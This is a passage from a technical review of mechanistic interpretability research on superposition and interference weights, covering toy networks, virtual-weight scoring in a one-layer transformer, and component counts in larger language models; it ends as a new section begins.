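A lower loss also doesn't prove that the surviving weights are the intended circuit. Arora and colleagues could check this because they knew A. A gradient-based method recovered A's connections best, while the learned ranking did best on the loss. Training a ranking on the loss favors keeping accidental weights that cancel errors. Both methods did far better than the four measures that take little compute, which suggests that those measures were partly responsible for the poor separation in the earlier comparison.

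### When overlap helps

So far, the features in these tasks have mostly been independent. When features tend to occur together, their overlap can bring a readout closer to its correct value. Prieto and colleagues found this constructive interference between words such as "December" and "Christmas".

Two features in one dimension are enough to show interference. Features A and B each take the value 0 or 1, and both are represented by the same vector of length 1/√2. When A is 1, it contributes 1/2 to its own readout, and when B is 1, it adds another 1/2 through the overlap. The table compares A's readout with and without that overlap, leaving out any bias or ReLU.

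| Active | Correct value for A | With the overlap | Overlap deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| A only | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| B only | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |

The overlap corrects the first row but adds error to the last, so whether it helps depends on how often each case occurs. Suppose each feature is active on 10% of inputs. If 80% of the inputs with A also contain B, the average squared error is 0.010 with the overlap and 0.025 without it, so deleting the overlap does harm. If the features are independent, the error is 0.045 with the overlap and still 0.025 without it, so deleting it helps. The two errors are equal when half the inputs with A also contain B.

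The weight from B to A is 1/2 in both cases, so the weights alone don't show whether it helps. The two definitions of interference also disagree when A and B usually occur together. A network with enough room would copy A and B separately, and the ideal weight between them would be zero, so the definition based on the ideal weight counts the overlap as interference however often the features occur together. The definition based on the loss counts it as a real weight when they usually do.

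Prieto and colleagues show that, in general, a linear network can reconstruct its features perfectly if they vary together so closely that their inputs occupy no more dimensions than the network has. The interference on feature i is then (1 − |wᵢ|²)fᵢ, where |wᵢ| is the length of the feature's direction and fᵢ is its strength. This is the part of the signal that the feature's own weight does not supply, which is 1/2 in the first row of the table.

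Real data meet this condition only approximately. The benefit is greatest when a few broad patterns account for most of the variation. A penalty on large weights encourages constructive interference because storing n features at full length takes a total squared length of n, while relying on shared patterns takes only d, the number of dimensions. In the two-feature example, the totals are 2 and 1.

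In the networks that Prieto and colleagues trained on Wikipedia text, the output for "Beatles" was close to zero when it was the only word in the input. Other words improved its reconstruction in 81% of the test passages that contained it. Related words can also cause false positives when "Beatles" is absent, which a negative bias and a ReLU suppressed. The usual account of interference as something to filter out therefore still applied, even to a word whose reconstruction benefited from it.

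The mix of mechanisms varied from word to word. In one network with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, while another 4,073 needed the non-linear step. Prieto and colleagues have no full mathematical account of when each mechanism dominates.

Constructive interference also complicates the comparison between training runs. Overlaps that follow from the statistics of the data should tend to recur in networks trained on the same data, so they would look like real weights. Treating them as real is reasonable if the aim is to explain performance. Failure to recur still suggests that a connection is accidental, but a connection that does recur might not exist without compression.

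### A mistaken case of computation in superposition

Overlap can also mislead researchers about what a toy network computes. In 2025, Braun and colleagues presented a trained network that seemed to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. If it did, it would be spreading useful computation over shared neurons, much like the hand-built constructions of Hänni and colleagues.

The evidence was that, when inputs were sparse, the trained network had a lower loss than an obvious alternative, in which 50 neurons handle 50 of the inputs perfectly and ignore the rest. For an input drawn uniformly from −1 to 1, the average of ReLU(x)² is 1/6, so ignoring half the inputs gives an average loss of 1/12, or about 0.0833, per input.

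In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced the advantage to how the network represented its inputs. Each of the 100 features had a fixed random direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. The stream had enough dimensions to represent them all without overlap, but random directions overlap by about 0.03. Each input the network read from the stream therefore included a small mixture of the others.

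The network's target was ReLU(x) + x, and the stream was supposed to supply the x. Because it supplied a slightly mixed version, the neurons could also reduce the loss by correcting the mixture. Bhagat and colleagues showed that this amounts to training the neurons on a different target:

y = ReLU(x) + Mx

The matrix M describes the mixing, which entered the task by accident. With M set to zero, the network no longer beat 0.0833 on sparse inputs. A network trained with the mixing lost its advantage immediately when training continued without it. Random mixing matrices produced a similar advantage, which grew with the strength of the mixing until a typical entry reached about 0.03.

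The neurons' weights also lay mostly along the 50 strongest directions of M. A solution the researchers built from M alone also beat 0.0833 but did not match the trained network. They could not fully work out how the network operates, which is why the title includes "probably". Their result removes one apparent example of computation in superposition but does not affect the mathematical constructions.

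On sparse inputs, the trained network spread each feature over several neurons, which together produced about 70% of the correct response. Someone who ablated those neurons might well have concluded that each supplied a small share of the 100 intended functions. But the network's advantage over the simple solution depended on small overlaps in the stream. Knowing the intended task was not enough to prevent this mistake, because the network was trained on a slightly different task.

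### What carries over to language models

Toy networks are most useful for checking methods. If a measure can't find interference that is known to be there, there is little reason to trust it on a real model. *Superposition as Lossy Compression (2025)* tests its measure of superposition on 100 toy networks that each compress 20 features into five neurons. The measure correlates at 0.99 with the interference visible in the networks' weights. The paper then checks whether the measure still works on features that another network has extracted, because researchers have only extracted features when they study a real model.

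The toy networks can't show how much of a language model's tail of small circuit contributions is interference. Their designers choose the number of features, how often each is active and which ones occur together, and these choices largely determine how much interference there is. In a language model, researchers have to infer the features as well as the circuit. If they merge two features by mistake, a useful connection to one will look like a spurious connection to the other.

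The networks are also shallow, with no layer after the final ReLU to adapt to the noise or amplify it. Olah et al. and Arora et al. delete single virtual weights, whereas circuit studies usually remove whole heads or neurons, along with any useful connections they carry.

The loss-based definition is the easier of the two to use in a language model because it doesn't require knowing the ideal network. Researchers can remove a connection and see whether the model's predictions of real text get better or worse. Turner and colleagues use this definition to make that kind of measurement in a trained transformer.

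## A one-layer language model with its connections scored

Turner, Wu and Batson chose a transformer small enough that they could write out every virtual weight. The model has one layer, with four attention heads and 1,024 neurons, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. It has about 2.9 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on about 98 million tokens of English text and code. Its loss was still falling when training stopped.

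The model also has no normalisation, the step in which most transformers rescale the residual stream. Without it, every path through the stream is a fixed product of matrices, so a single number can describe a connection in every context.

### From 2.9 million parameters to 331 million virtual weights

A virtual weight can be interpreted only if the things it connects are meaningful. Tokens and text positions are, but neurons are harder to interpret because they tend to respond to several unrelated things. Turner and colleagues therefore replaced the MLP (multilayer perceptron), the part of the layer that contains the neurons, with a transcoder. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a transcoder as a wider layer with few active units that learns to approximate the MLP. Each unit serves as a feature, and this transcoder has 4,096 features in place of the 1,024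 neurons.

The transcoder does not match the MLP perfectly. The researchers add the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's output back in as an error term, so the rewritten model makes exactly the same predictions as the original. They do not score this term, so the counts below leave out any useful computation it contains.

The rewritten model has six families of connections. The inputs in the table are the 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, 5,120 in all.

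| Family | Dimensions | Virtual weights |
|---|---|---|
| Input to output score | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Feature to output score | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16.8 million |
| Input to feature | 5,120 × 4,096 | 21.0 million |
| Input to output score, through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Input to feature, through a head | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83.9 million |
| Input to input, deciding where a head attends | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104.9 million |

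There are 331,350,016 virtual weights in total, or about 114 for each original parameter. Training could not adjust these weights separately, because changing one token's embedding changes the direct weights from that token to all 4,096 output scores.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues give each weight two scores. Effectiveness measures how much the weight changes the model's predictions, for better or worse. Let a be the list of amounts that the weight adds to the output scores on one token of text, and let p be the model's output probabilities. Then

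effectiveness(w) = ½ × average over tokens of the variance of a under p

This is the half-variance from the theory section, in nats. If a weight w connects a source with activation s to a single output score j, it adds sw to that score and nothing to the others. The formula becomes

effectiveness(w) = ½w² × average of s²pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

A large weight can therefore have little effect, either because its source is rarely active or because token j is never plausible when the source is active.

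The average doesn't involve w, so the researchers can compute it for every source and target in one pass over the text. The other families need longer formulas. For a weight that feeds a feature, the researchers calculated how much the feature's activation would change without the weight, including whether the feature would switch on or off. They estimated effectiveness for all 331 million weights on about 537 million tokens.

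Helpfulness is the ΔL from the toy networks, the average rise in loss when researchers remove the weight. Let yⱼ be 1 when j is the token that comes next and 0 otherwise. For a weight that feeds a single output score,

helpfulness(w) = average of [ln(1 − pⱼ(1 − exp(−sw))) + yⱼsw]

When sw is small, this is close to

helpfulness(w) ≈ effectiveness(w) + w × average of s(yⱼ − pⱼ)

The second term depends on whether the model predicts token j too rarely or too often when the source is active. If training could adjust this weight alone to its best value, that average would be zero, and the weight's helpfulness would be about equal to its effectiveness. A harmful weight therefore suggests that training could not adjust the weight freely or had not finished.

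Measuring helpfulness takes little compute for the three families that feed output scores. For the other three, researchers have to rerun the model without each weight they want to test. Turner and colleagues therefore measured helpfulness mostly on samples of weights, using a billion tokens for their random sample of the whole model.

### From "IN" to "utions"

The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a neurotransmitter, in all-capitals text. At the last step the current token is "IN" and the right continuation is "E". Turner and colleagues split the prediction into the contributions of the direct path, the attention heads and the MLP. The direct path gives its highest score to " Mrs", attention to "ely", and the MLP to "ATION", which would make the non-existent word ACETYLCHOLINATION. The model still predicts "E" because all three score it fairly highly.

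The largest direct weight from "IN" is to the output score for "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so yⱼ is always 0 and only the logarithm term remains in the helpfulness formula. This term is always negative for a positive weight, so the weight can only make the predictions worse. Nothing in training would have favored a large value if the weight could have been set separately. Turner and colleagues attribute the weight to superposition. To their knowledge, nobody had previously demonstrated such an interference weight in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss.

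However, the effect is very small, with the weight's effectiveness about a thousand times smaller than that of the most effective weights from "IN". This can happen even when the harmful weight is the larger one. For example, suppose that "IN" makes up one token in a thousand, and that the plausible token in the second row follows it 10% of the time.

| Weight from "IN" | Probability of the target after "IN" | Effectiveness (nats) | Helpfulness (nats) |
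|---|---|---|---|
| 2, to an implausible token | 0.001% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ | −0.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1, to a plausible token | 10% | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ |

When the researchers ranked the real weights from "IN" by effectiveness, "utions" dropped out of the top places. "E" rose to second, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. The other leading weights also connected it to plausible continuations in capitals.

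Superposition may not explain every harmful weight in this model. Some may be left over from the random starting values, because training corrects a weight very slowly when it hardly affects the loss, and this model had not finished training. Longer training should shrink these leftover weights, but it can't remove the compromises that come from having only 256 dimensions.

### Size, effectiveness and harm

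The weights from "IN" to the output scores differ much more in effectiveness than in size. Their median size is about a third of the maximum, while their median effectiveness is one ten-thousandth of the maximum. Effectiveness varies smoothly over ten orders of magnitude, with no gap that would naturally separate real connections from interference.

For some features, the size of a weight is a good guide to whether it helps. One feature in the transcoder responds to Chinese text, and its largest weights promote the bytes that begin Chinese characters and suppress tokens such as " European". Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in French and other European languages, but its largest weights are to Arabic-script tokens and are ineffective or harmful. Ranking the weights by effectiveness moves these down but leaves other harmful weights among the helpful ones.

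A small weight can also be essential. One feature fires on line breaks in blocks of code, but its largest positive incoming weights come from positions in the text, and its weight from the line-break token is small. This is the feature whose two sources of position information nearly cancel, together supplying only about 30% of the input it needs to fire. Most of the input comes from attention to code words such as "public". Other whitespace tokens attract similar attention, but strong negative weights mean they need more input to activate the feature. The small line-break weight and these negative weights are among the most effective and helpful, so a diagram of the largest positive connections would miss how the feature works.

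To compare effectiveness and harm more generally, Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights from the six families, oversampling the most and least effective. The least effective weights had almost no influence on the loss. Moderately effective weights included both helpful and harmful ones, but the most effective were all helpful. In every family, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Ranking the weights by size did not produce a consistent gap like this.

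### What deleting the least effective weights costs

Turner and colleagues then deleted weights in order, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on held-out text. The natural comparison is with how much the model has learned. Guessing uniformly among 4,096 tokens gives a loss of ln 4,096, or 8.32 nats. The intact model's loss is 3.38 nats, an improvement of 4.94 nats over guessing.

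| Weights kept | Rise in loss (nats) | Share of the 4.94 nats |
|---|---|---|
| 55% (182 million) | 0.000146 | 0.003% |
| 30% (99 million) | 0.0107 | 0.2% |
| 15% (50 million) | 0.0702 | 1.4% |

The smallest of these models still recovers 98.6% of the loss when the baseline is uniform guessing. A baseline that used token frequencies would have a lower loss, so the same rise in loss would be a larger share of the gap between the baseline and the original model. At 1% density, where the number of virtual weights roughly matches the original parameter count, performance suffers badly.

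Most virtual weights are therefore close to irrelevant, as the definition of an interference weight allows. However, if the deleted weights were independent noise, deleting them would lower the loss by roughly their total effectiveness. The effectiveness cutoffs at the three points in the table limit that total to at most about 0.05 nats for the 85% of weights deleted in the last row. Deleting those weights instead raised the loss by 0.07 nats.

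As a group, then, the least effective weights behave more like the useful tail in the theory section than like the noisy one. However, the researchers set the weights to zero without keeping their average contribution, so part of the drop in performance may come from losing that constant. The ranking also ignores sign, so each cut removes helpful and harmful weights together.

### A random sample of 7,765 weights

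Turner and colleagues also measured helpfulness for 7,765 weights drawn at random from the whole model. Of these, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% were harmful on average. Many of the averages are too close to zero for their sign to be certain, but the helpful share is still in the tens of percent if we count only weights whose 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

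The positive and negative values differ much more in total than in number. The positive values add up to 1.44 × 10⁻⁴ nats and the negative ones to 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ in magnitude, a ratio of about 13 to 1. The most helpful 2.43% of the sampled weights account for 90% of the positive total, and the most helpful 13.6% account for 99%.

The whole model has about 42,700 times as many weights as the sample, so the totals scale to roughly 6.1 nats of help and 0.5 nats of harm. The table applies the same calculation to each group. These figures are extrapolations that nobody has measured directly.

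| Group | Share of all weights | Scaled number | Scaled total (nats) | Average per weight (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most helpful | 2.4% | 8 million | +5.5 | 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Next most helpful | 11.2% | 37 million | +0.55 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Other helpful weights | 34.0% | 113 million | +0.06 | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Harmful | about 40% | 131 million | −0.48 | −3.6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| No effect | 12.7% | 42 million | 0 | 0 |

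If the model's gain of 4.94 nats were spread evenly over all its virtual weights, each would contribute 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ nats. The 113 million weights in the third row average far less. With a billion tokens, an effect this small can be statistically significant without being important, so Turner and colleagues analyse effect sizes separately.

### Why the totals are uncertain

The scaled totals suggest a net benefit of about 5.7 nats, more than the model's entire gain over guessing. One reason for the excess is that researchers measure helpfulness one weight at a time, while the loss depends nonlinearly on the combined scores.

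Suppose that two weights each raise the right token's score by 3 relative to the only other candidate. Removing either one raises the loss by 0.05 nats, but removing both raises it by 0.69, so the separate effects add up to far less than the joint effect. When weights cancel, as the position inputs to the line-break feature do, the separate effects add up to more than the joint effect. The scaled total of 6.1 nats may include many pairs that cancel.

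Sampling error is the other reason. About 189 of the sampled weights account for 90% of the positive total. Even if all 189 contributed equally, random sampling would give the scaled total a standard error of about 0.4 nats, and the real error is larger because their contributions are unequal. The sample could also miss a small group of very important weights. If the model had 10,000 weights that each contributed 0.0001 nats, together they would contribute 1 nat, but a sample of this size would probably include none of them.

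The text also adds noise, because a single weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others. If a weight's helpfulness equals its effectiveness, the reasoning in the theory section implies that the number of tokens needed to distinguish its helpfulness from zero is about 8 divided by that value. For the weights at the 15% cutoff, this is about 10 billion tokens, ten times as many as the researchers used. Weights with no real effect are counted as helpful or harmful by chance, which inflates both totals but doesn't bias the difference between them.

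Turner and colleagues computed effectiveness for every weight, so its total of 5.2 nats offers a rough check on the sampled estimate of net helpfulness. The two totals should be about equal if the model's tendencies to predict tokens too often and too rarely cancelled out across the weights. The sampled estimate is 5.7 nats, so it probably has the right order of magnitude, but given the errors above, the agreement could partly be luck.

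### Noise or missed computation

The measurements give some support to both sides of the dispute. Harmful interference is common in the trained language model. The random sample had nearly as many harmful weights as helpful ones. But deleting the least effective weights made the model slightly worse, so those weights do not look like pure noise.

An explanation that kept only the most helpful 2.4% of the weights would leave out about 0.61 nats of help and 0.48 nats of harm. If the effects were additive, the loss would rise by only 0.14 nats, or 3% of the model's gain. Someone who saw only this net increase could think the explanation was missing 3% of the computation, when the increase would be the difference between two much larger amounts. A 30% error in the harmful total would be enough to double the net increase or bring it to zero.

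A positive score also doesn't show that a connection is part of the intended computation. Accidental effects should help about as often as they hurt, and 55% of the sampled weights with any effect are helpful, so many weakly helpful weights could be accidents that happen to lower the loss. Some may come from overlaps between features that occur together, which Prieto and colleagues found can reinforce a signal. Others may compensate for imperfect features, a possibility that Olah and colleagues raised, and several features in this transcoder do respond to unrelated things.

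The totals are better evidence than the counts. If accidents help and harm by similar amounts, they account for roughly 0.5 of the 6.1 nats of help, so the great majority of the help needs another explanation. Most of it comes from the most helpful 2.4% of the weights, but those 8 million connections are still nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

Researchers could also test an additive estimate. If it is right, keeping the most helpful 13.6% of the weights and deleting the rest should remove 0.06 nats of help and 0.48 nats of harm, and so improve the model by about 0.4 nats. Scoring the whole model this way would take a great deal of computation, but the three families that feed output scores contain about 122 million weights, and calculating their helpfulness takes little. If deleting the harmful weights in those families barely improved the model, much of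 their apparent harm would depend on the rest of the network staying as it is.

### Would a better basis be sparser?

Turner and colleagues had hoped that removing interference would leave a sparse model that people could read directly. They argue that it didn't because tokens and transcoder features are the wrong basis, or set of units, for describing the connections. The same computation can be dense in one basis and sparse in another. They suggest that the model may group tokens into categories, such as languages or parts of speech, and apply simple rules to the groups.

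Suppose the model has learned that any of 1,000 word-ending tokens may precede any of 2,000 word-starting tokens. The rule takes 2 million connections if they run between individual tokens, and each one helps a little. With one feature for "ends a word" and another for "starts a word", it takes 1,000 connections into the first feature, one between the two, and 2,000 out of the second, or 3,001 in all. The 2 million small weights are parts of a single rule, which is split up because individual tokens were chosen as the basis.

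In *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders*, Drori trained features for a six-layer model so that each could depend on only some of the earlier ones. One feature, for capitalised words after "of", still had 169 incoming connections. Most came from features that respond to "of" in different contexts, though a single "of" feature would have been enough.

As a general claim, however, the better-basis reply is hard to refute, since even if one search for a sparse basis fails, another might succeed. It is also too easy to satisfy, because linear algebra guarantees a basis with very few connections. Any matrix can be split into pairs of input and output patterns in which each input pattern affects only its partner. The 21 million direct weights from inputs to output scores pass through 256 dimensions, so at most 256 such pairs describe them all. But this moves the complexity from the connections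 into the features, because each pattern can involve thousands of tokens and listing the patterns takes about 2.4 million numbers.

*The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) describes a method based on a similar idea, with features chosen to interact sparsely from one layer to the next. The method recovered interpretable structure in toy models. In two small language models, the interactions remained fairly dense and the features were no easier to interpret than those from a standard method.

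Turner and colleagues would recognise a better basis by whether researchers could discard the vast majority of its weights as ineffective or harmful, leaving a sparse, helpful set to interpret. This criterion becomes falsifiable once someone fixes the numbers in advance. For example, someone might predict that a named method, applied to this same model, will keep the loss within 0.01 nats using 1% of the connections, where the present basis needs about 30%. The prediction would also need to limit the number of features and the size of the unscored error term, since a method could otherwise shift the complexity into them.

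The original model has to stay unchanged, because further training may change how it computes its answers. In *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) cut attention connections to about 0.4% in models of up to 7 billion parameters while retaining the original loss. This shows that a sparse model can perform as well as the original, but the two may compute their answers differently. Models trained with mostly zero weights from the start, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), may also compute differently from ordinary models.

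A low loss with few connections is not enough to validate a new basis either. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Drori invented a nonsense task in which a sentence with a male name should continue with "is" and one with a female name with "when". Pruning produced a circuit of about 30 units that did this with over 95% accuracy, even though the model had never learned the task. The circuit for the real task, choosing between "he" and "she", had about 10 units. A fair test of a new basis would therefore also check that the remaining connections behave as they do in the intact model, including on inputs that were not used to choose them.

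Researchers can also make the requirement of interpretability more precise. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes a procedure in which a language model proposes rules for when a single weight matters. The network then runs with that weight switched on only where the rule applies. If the network's predictions barely change, the rule describes the weight well.

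Alternatively, the basis may be adequate and the ranking poor. Turner and colleagues doubt that any other way of scoring weights would do much better, because so many weights are helpful. But 90% of the sampled benefit comes from only 2.43% of them, and the ranking that Arora and colleagues learned on the toy network far outperformed simple scores there. If a learned ranking kept the language model's loss low with a few percent of the present connections, there would be much less reason to think the basis is inadequate.

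Some methods search directly for sparse connections. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) presents a method that learns features on both sides of an MLP while penalising dense connections between them. In Drori's attempt, the features reconstructed the model's activity better when allowed more connections, but most of them never activated. The approach remained unproven. Drori still thought the approach was right, but accepted that if it cannot be made to work, the intuition that each feature depends on only a few others may have to change.

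## How many components language models need, and what changes the number

Turner and colleagues could score every connection because their model was tiny. For larger models, researchers usually count how many neurons, heads or connections one prediction or one task needs. Their counts range from two components to more than 200,000, and much of that variation comes from the counting method.

### Fifty-three components or twenty-four thousand

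Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, trained a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small and divided it into 46,080 components. Each component is either a neuron or one channel of an attention head, meaning one of the 64 numbers the head computes at each position. A component writes a fixed direction scaled by its activation. Its direct push on the predicted token is the dot product of what it writes with the token's direction, as in the theory section. Oskin measures the token's direction relative to the average token and holds the final normalisation at its actual value, so the pushes add up exactly to the net score that the components give the token.

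The number of components needed to supply 90% of this score depends on which total the 90% is taken from. Suppose that two components push a token up by 6 and 4, forty others push it up by 1 each, and another forty push it down by 1 each. The net push is 10, which the two largest components supply by themselves. The upward pushes add up to 50, and reaching 90% of that takes 37 components. Ignoring sign, the pushes add up to 90, and reaching 90% of that takes 73.

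The gap is far wider in Oskin's model, where the downward pushes add up to a median of 20 times the net push. The net is then about 2.4% of the sum of all the pushes' absolute sizes. Across all eighteen models in the study, the median ratio of downward pushes to the net is seven.

The net of 1,000 random-sign terms is typically about 4% of their summed sizes, and for 46,080 terms it is about 0.6%. The model's 2.4% is higher than chance would typically produce with 46,080 terms, but Oskin examined the token that the model ranked first, and the largest of 50,000 random sums is typically about 4.2 standard deviations above the average. The right-hand column below allows for this. It assumes that every component pushes on every token independently, with normally distributed pushes of equal spread.

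| | Oskin's model | Random pushes (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Downward pushes ÷ net | 20 | 20 |
| Components for 90% of the net | 53 | about 290 |
| Components for 90% of the upward pushes | 11,974 | about 14,900 |
| Components for 90% of all pushes, ignoring sign | 23,971 | about 29,800 |

Random pushes would cancel about as much as the real ones do in this model. They would also give a signed count in the hundreds instead of the tens of thousands, because a few large pushes are enough to reach a small net total. A low signed count is therefore weak evidence for a small circuit. However, the real model needs 53 components where random pushes would need 290, so its largest pushes are unusually large.

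The ratio expected from random pushes grows with the number of components, reaching about 70 for the largest model in the study. Since the median measured ratio is seven, the components' pushes cancel less than random pushes would in at least half the models.

### What the cancelling pushes consist of

The downward pushes might come from components dedicated to suppressing particular answers. To test this, Oskin paired positions that share their last four tokens but where the model confidently predicts different answers. If the model predicts X at one position and Y at the other, any component that suppresses X should appear at the position where it predicts Y.

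In the baseline model, 26% of the components supplied 90% of the pushes against the losing token, and the share was the same after Oskin shuffled the signs of all the pushes on that token. In five other models, the shares before and after shuffling agreed to within a percentage point. Removing the eight components that pushed hardest against the losing token raised its score about as much as doing the same for another plausible token raised that token's score. These results are consistent with the pushes coming from accidental overlaps.

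Another measurement fits the interference explanation less well. Oskin split each component's activation into its average over positions and its deviation from that average. In the baseline model, the averages supplied about three quarters of both the upward and the downward pushes, compared with about half in GPT-2 and a quarter in Gemma-3 and Qwen2.5. Interference from features active only occasionally should vary with the input, whereas a constant push works like a fixed preference for some tokens over others. Zero ablation and mean ablation can therefore give different results for the same tail.

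The neurons' activation function also matters. The baseline uses GELU, which lets a nearly inactive neuron produce a small negative output where ReLU would give zero. In a ReLU model trained on the same data, the signed count was 32 and the count that ignores sign was 3,133, about 87% lower than in the baseline. This comparison doesn't isolate the activation function, because the ReLU model also had modified attention heads and predicted text less well. But OPT, the only ReLU model among twelve that other groups had trained, also showed by far the least cancellation of the twelve. Many of the tiny contributions in a GELU model may exist because its neurons rarely output exactly zero.

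Oskin attributes most of the tail to maintenance, which means carrying information between layers and keeping the residual stream organised. The main evidence is a linear map, fitted separately for each layer, that predicts the stream after the layer from the stream before it. On new text, the predicted direction accounted for a median of 74% of a layer's update by length, or about 55% by squared length. When Oskin replaced one layer's output with the map's prediction at the position being read, the top token stayed the same in a median of 92% of predictions.

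This suggests that many small contributions do the same thing whatever the model is about to predict. They may still be needed, because linear maps can be useful. For example, the direct path that makes "Obama" more likely after "Barack" is also linear.

### From a count to a working circuit

The signed count covers direct pushes only, so a component that works by changing a later component gets no credit. When Oskin also traced what feeds each component, and what feeds those in turn, the median rose from 53 to 736, or 1.6% of the model. Several other choices move the number:

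- Counting whole heads instead of channels lowers it from 53 to 24.
- Less confident predictions need more components. The figures here are for predictions with a probability of at least 0.3.
- Five training runs that differed only in their random seed gave medians from 45 to 107.
- A run that failed to train properly gave a count of one, so a very small count can mean that a model has learned little.

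Measuring direct pushes also favours late layers, which write closer to the output. Oskin's method gave the later half of the baseline about twice as much credit as the earlier half. But removing the top 16 components of either half had a similar effect, changing 32% and 29% of predictions.

The choice of unit also matters for whole tasks. Oskin cites work in which Marks and colleagues needed about 1,500 components when they used neurons, but only about 100 when they used features from a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few active features at a time. For subject–verb agreement, Arora and colleagues found that about 100 neurons were enough, so using neurons does not always produce a long tail of small contributions.

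Components that supply 90% of a token's net score do not necessarily reproduce 90% of the model's performance. When Oskin zeroed every GPT-2 component outside the signed count at the position being read, the model still chose the same token in only half the cases. The zeroed components may have contributed through later layers, or zeroing so much of the model may have produced activations it never normally has.

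Oskin searched for sets of components that reproduce the token. The search adds components that supply missing inputs until the model gives the right answer, then removes every component the model can do without. The median set had eight components in the baseline and between two and sixteen in the twelve outside models. Eight components chosen at random never reproduced the token, and the eight with the largest pushes did so 7% of the time.

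However, the search is given the target token and changes the set of components until the model produces it. There are about 5 × 10³² possible sets of eight components and only about 50,000 tokens, so a set that yields a given token may exist even if the model doesn't normally use it that way. Drori found a circuit for a nonsense task, which shows that this risk is real. Oskin checked that the sets depend on context and found that in a different context they produced the original token only 7% of the time. A harder control would run the same search for a token the model did not predict.

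A set also passes the test if the right token is still the most likely one, even if its probability falls from 90% to 10%, which would add 2.2 nats to the loss on that token. These very small sets therefore aren't evidence that the rest of the model contributes nothing to its predictions.

### Does a larger model use a smaller share?

The signed count grows much more slowly than model size. It was 81 of 46,080 components in GPT-2 and 191 of 630,784 in Qwen2.5 7B, so the share fell from about 0.18% to 0.03%. Oskin interprets this to mean that larger models are more concentrated, but notes that the sample is too small to fit a curve.

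Part of the fall is arithmetic, since even with purely random pushes, the share needed to reach 90% of the net would drop from about 0.6% to 0.16% over the same range. This is because the net shrinks relative to the individual pushes. The models also differ in training data, vocabulary and activation function. Gemma-3 1B and OLMo-2 1B are about the same size, but Gemma needed 208 components and OLMo only 76.

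### A robust model with a shorter tail

If interference causes the tail, a model with less superposition should have a shorter one. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) tests this indirectly with adversarial training, in which a model learns to predict well despite small changes to its token embeddings that are chosen to raise its loss as much as possible.

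Elimadi started from the released GPT-2 small and trained two copies further on the same billion tokens, one with these attacks (the robust model) and one without (the standard model). The attacks raised the robust model's loss by 0.36 nats, compared with 1.64 for the standard model. Both models still solved indirect object identification (completing the sentence about Anna and Tom with the right name) almost perfectly.

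Elimadi treated the model as a graph of 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks, joined by 32,491 edges. Elimadi scored the edges with a gradient-based method, kept the highest-scoring ones, and gave every other edge its value on a prompt with the names swapped. Faithfulness measures how much of the model's preference for the right name survives. Like loss recovered, it is a percentage, with 0% for the swapped prompt and 100% for the intact model.

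| Faithfulness first reached | Edges, standard model | Edges, robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

The standard model needs fewer edges than the robust model at 70%, and the two are level at 80% and 85%. The robust model has the smaller circuit only above 85%. Reaching 95% takes 49% of all the edges in the standard model and 6% in the robust one, so the difference is almost entirely in the range above 85%.

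The difference looks smaller on the full curves. With 1,000 edges, the standard model reached 87% faithfulness and the robust model 91%. The standard model's curve is nearly flat in this range, gaining only four percentage points between 1,000 and 8,000 edges, so a small difference in faithfulness produces the fourfold gap in edges at the 90% line. The robust model reached 97% with 2,000 edges but fell back to 92% with 4,000. If faithfulness must stay above 95% as the circuit grows, the robust model needs 8,000 edges, and its advantage shrinks from eightfold to twofold.

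Elimadi counted edges only at set sizes that roughly doubled at each step, ran the analysis once per model on 200 prompts, and did not measure how much the standard model varies between training runs. Still, the direction of the difference was consistent. The four robust models that passed the study's checks all needed 1,000 or 2,000 edges for 90% and 2,000 for 95%. A second pair, trained on different text, needed 4,000 against 1,000 edges for 90% and 8,000 against 2,000 for 95%.

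As evidence that the robust model has simpler representations, Elimadi reports that a sparse autoencoder rebuilt its activations with 2.65% less error and that 26% fewer of the autoencoder's features were active on the task. The activations also varied along fewer main directions, by a measure that needs no autoencoder. Elimadi did not directly measure superposition, how much the features overlap, or how much noise they cause. For the claim that robust training reduces superposition, he cites his own earlier paper, where he attributes the reduction to models representing fewer features.

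A model that represents fewer features would have less interference, but it might also do less computation. Some features that are easy to attack still help a model predict. On a second task, which asks for a year later than a given one, the robust model scored 0.44 and the standard model 0.67. So the robust model may have a shorter tail because training removed noise, or because it no longer uses some of the weak clues the standard model relies on. Researchers could test which by ablating the standard model's extra edges on ordinary text and checking whether its loss rises or falls.

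### Training for sparse connections

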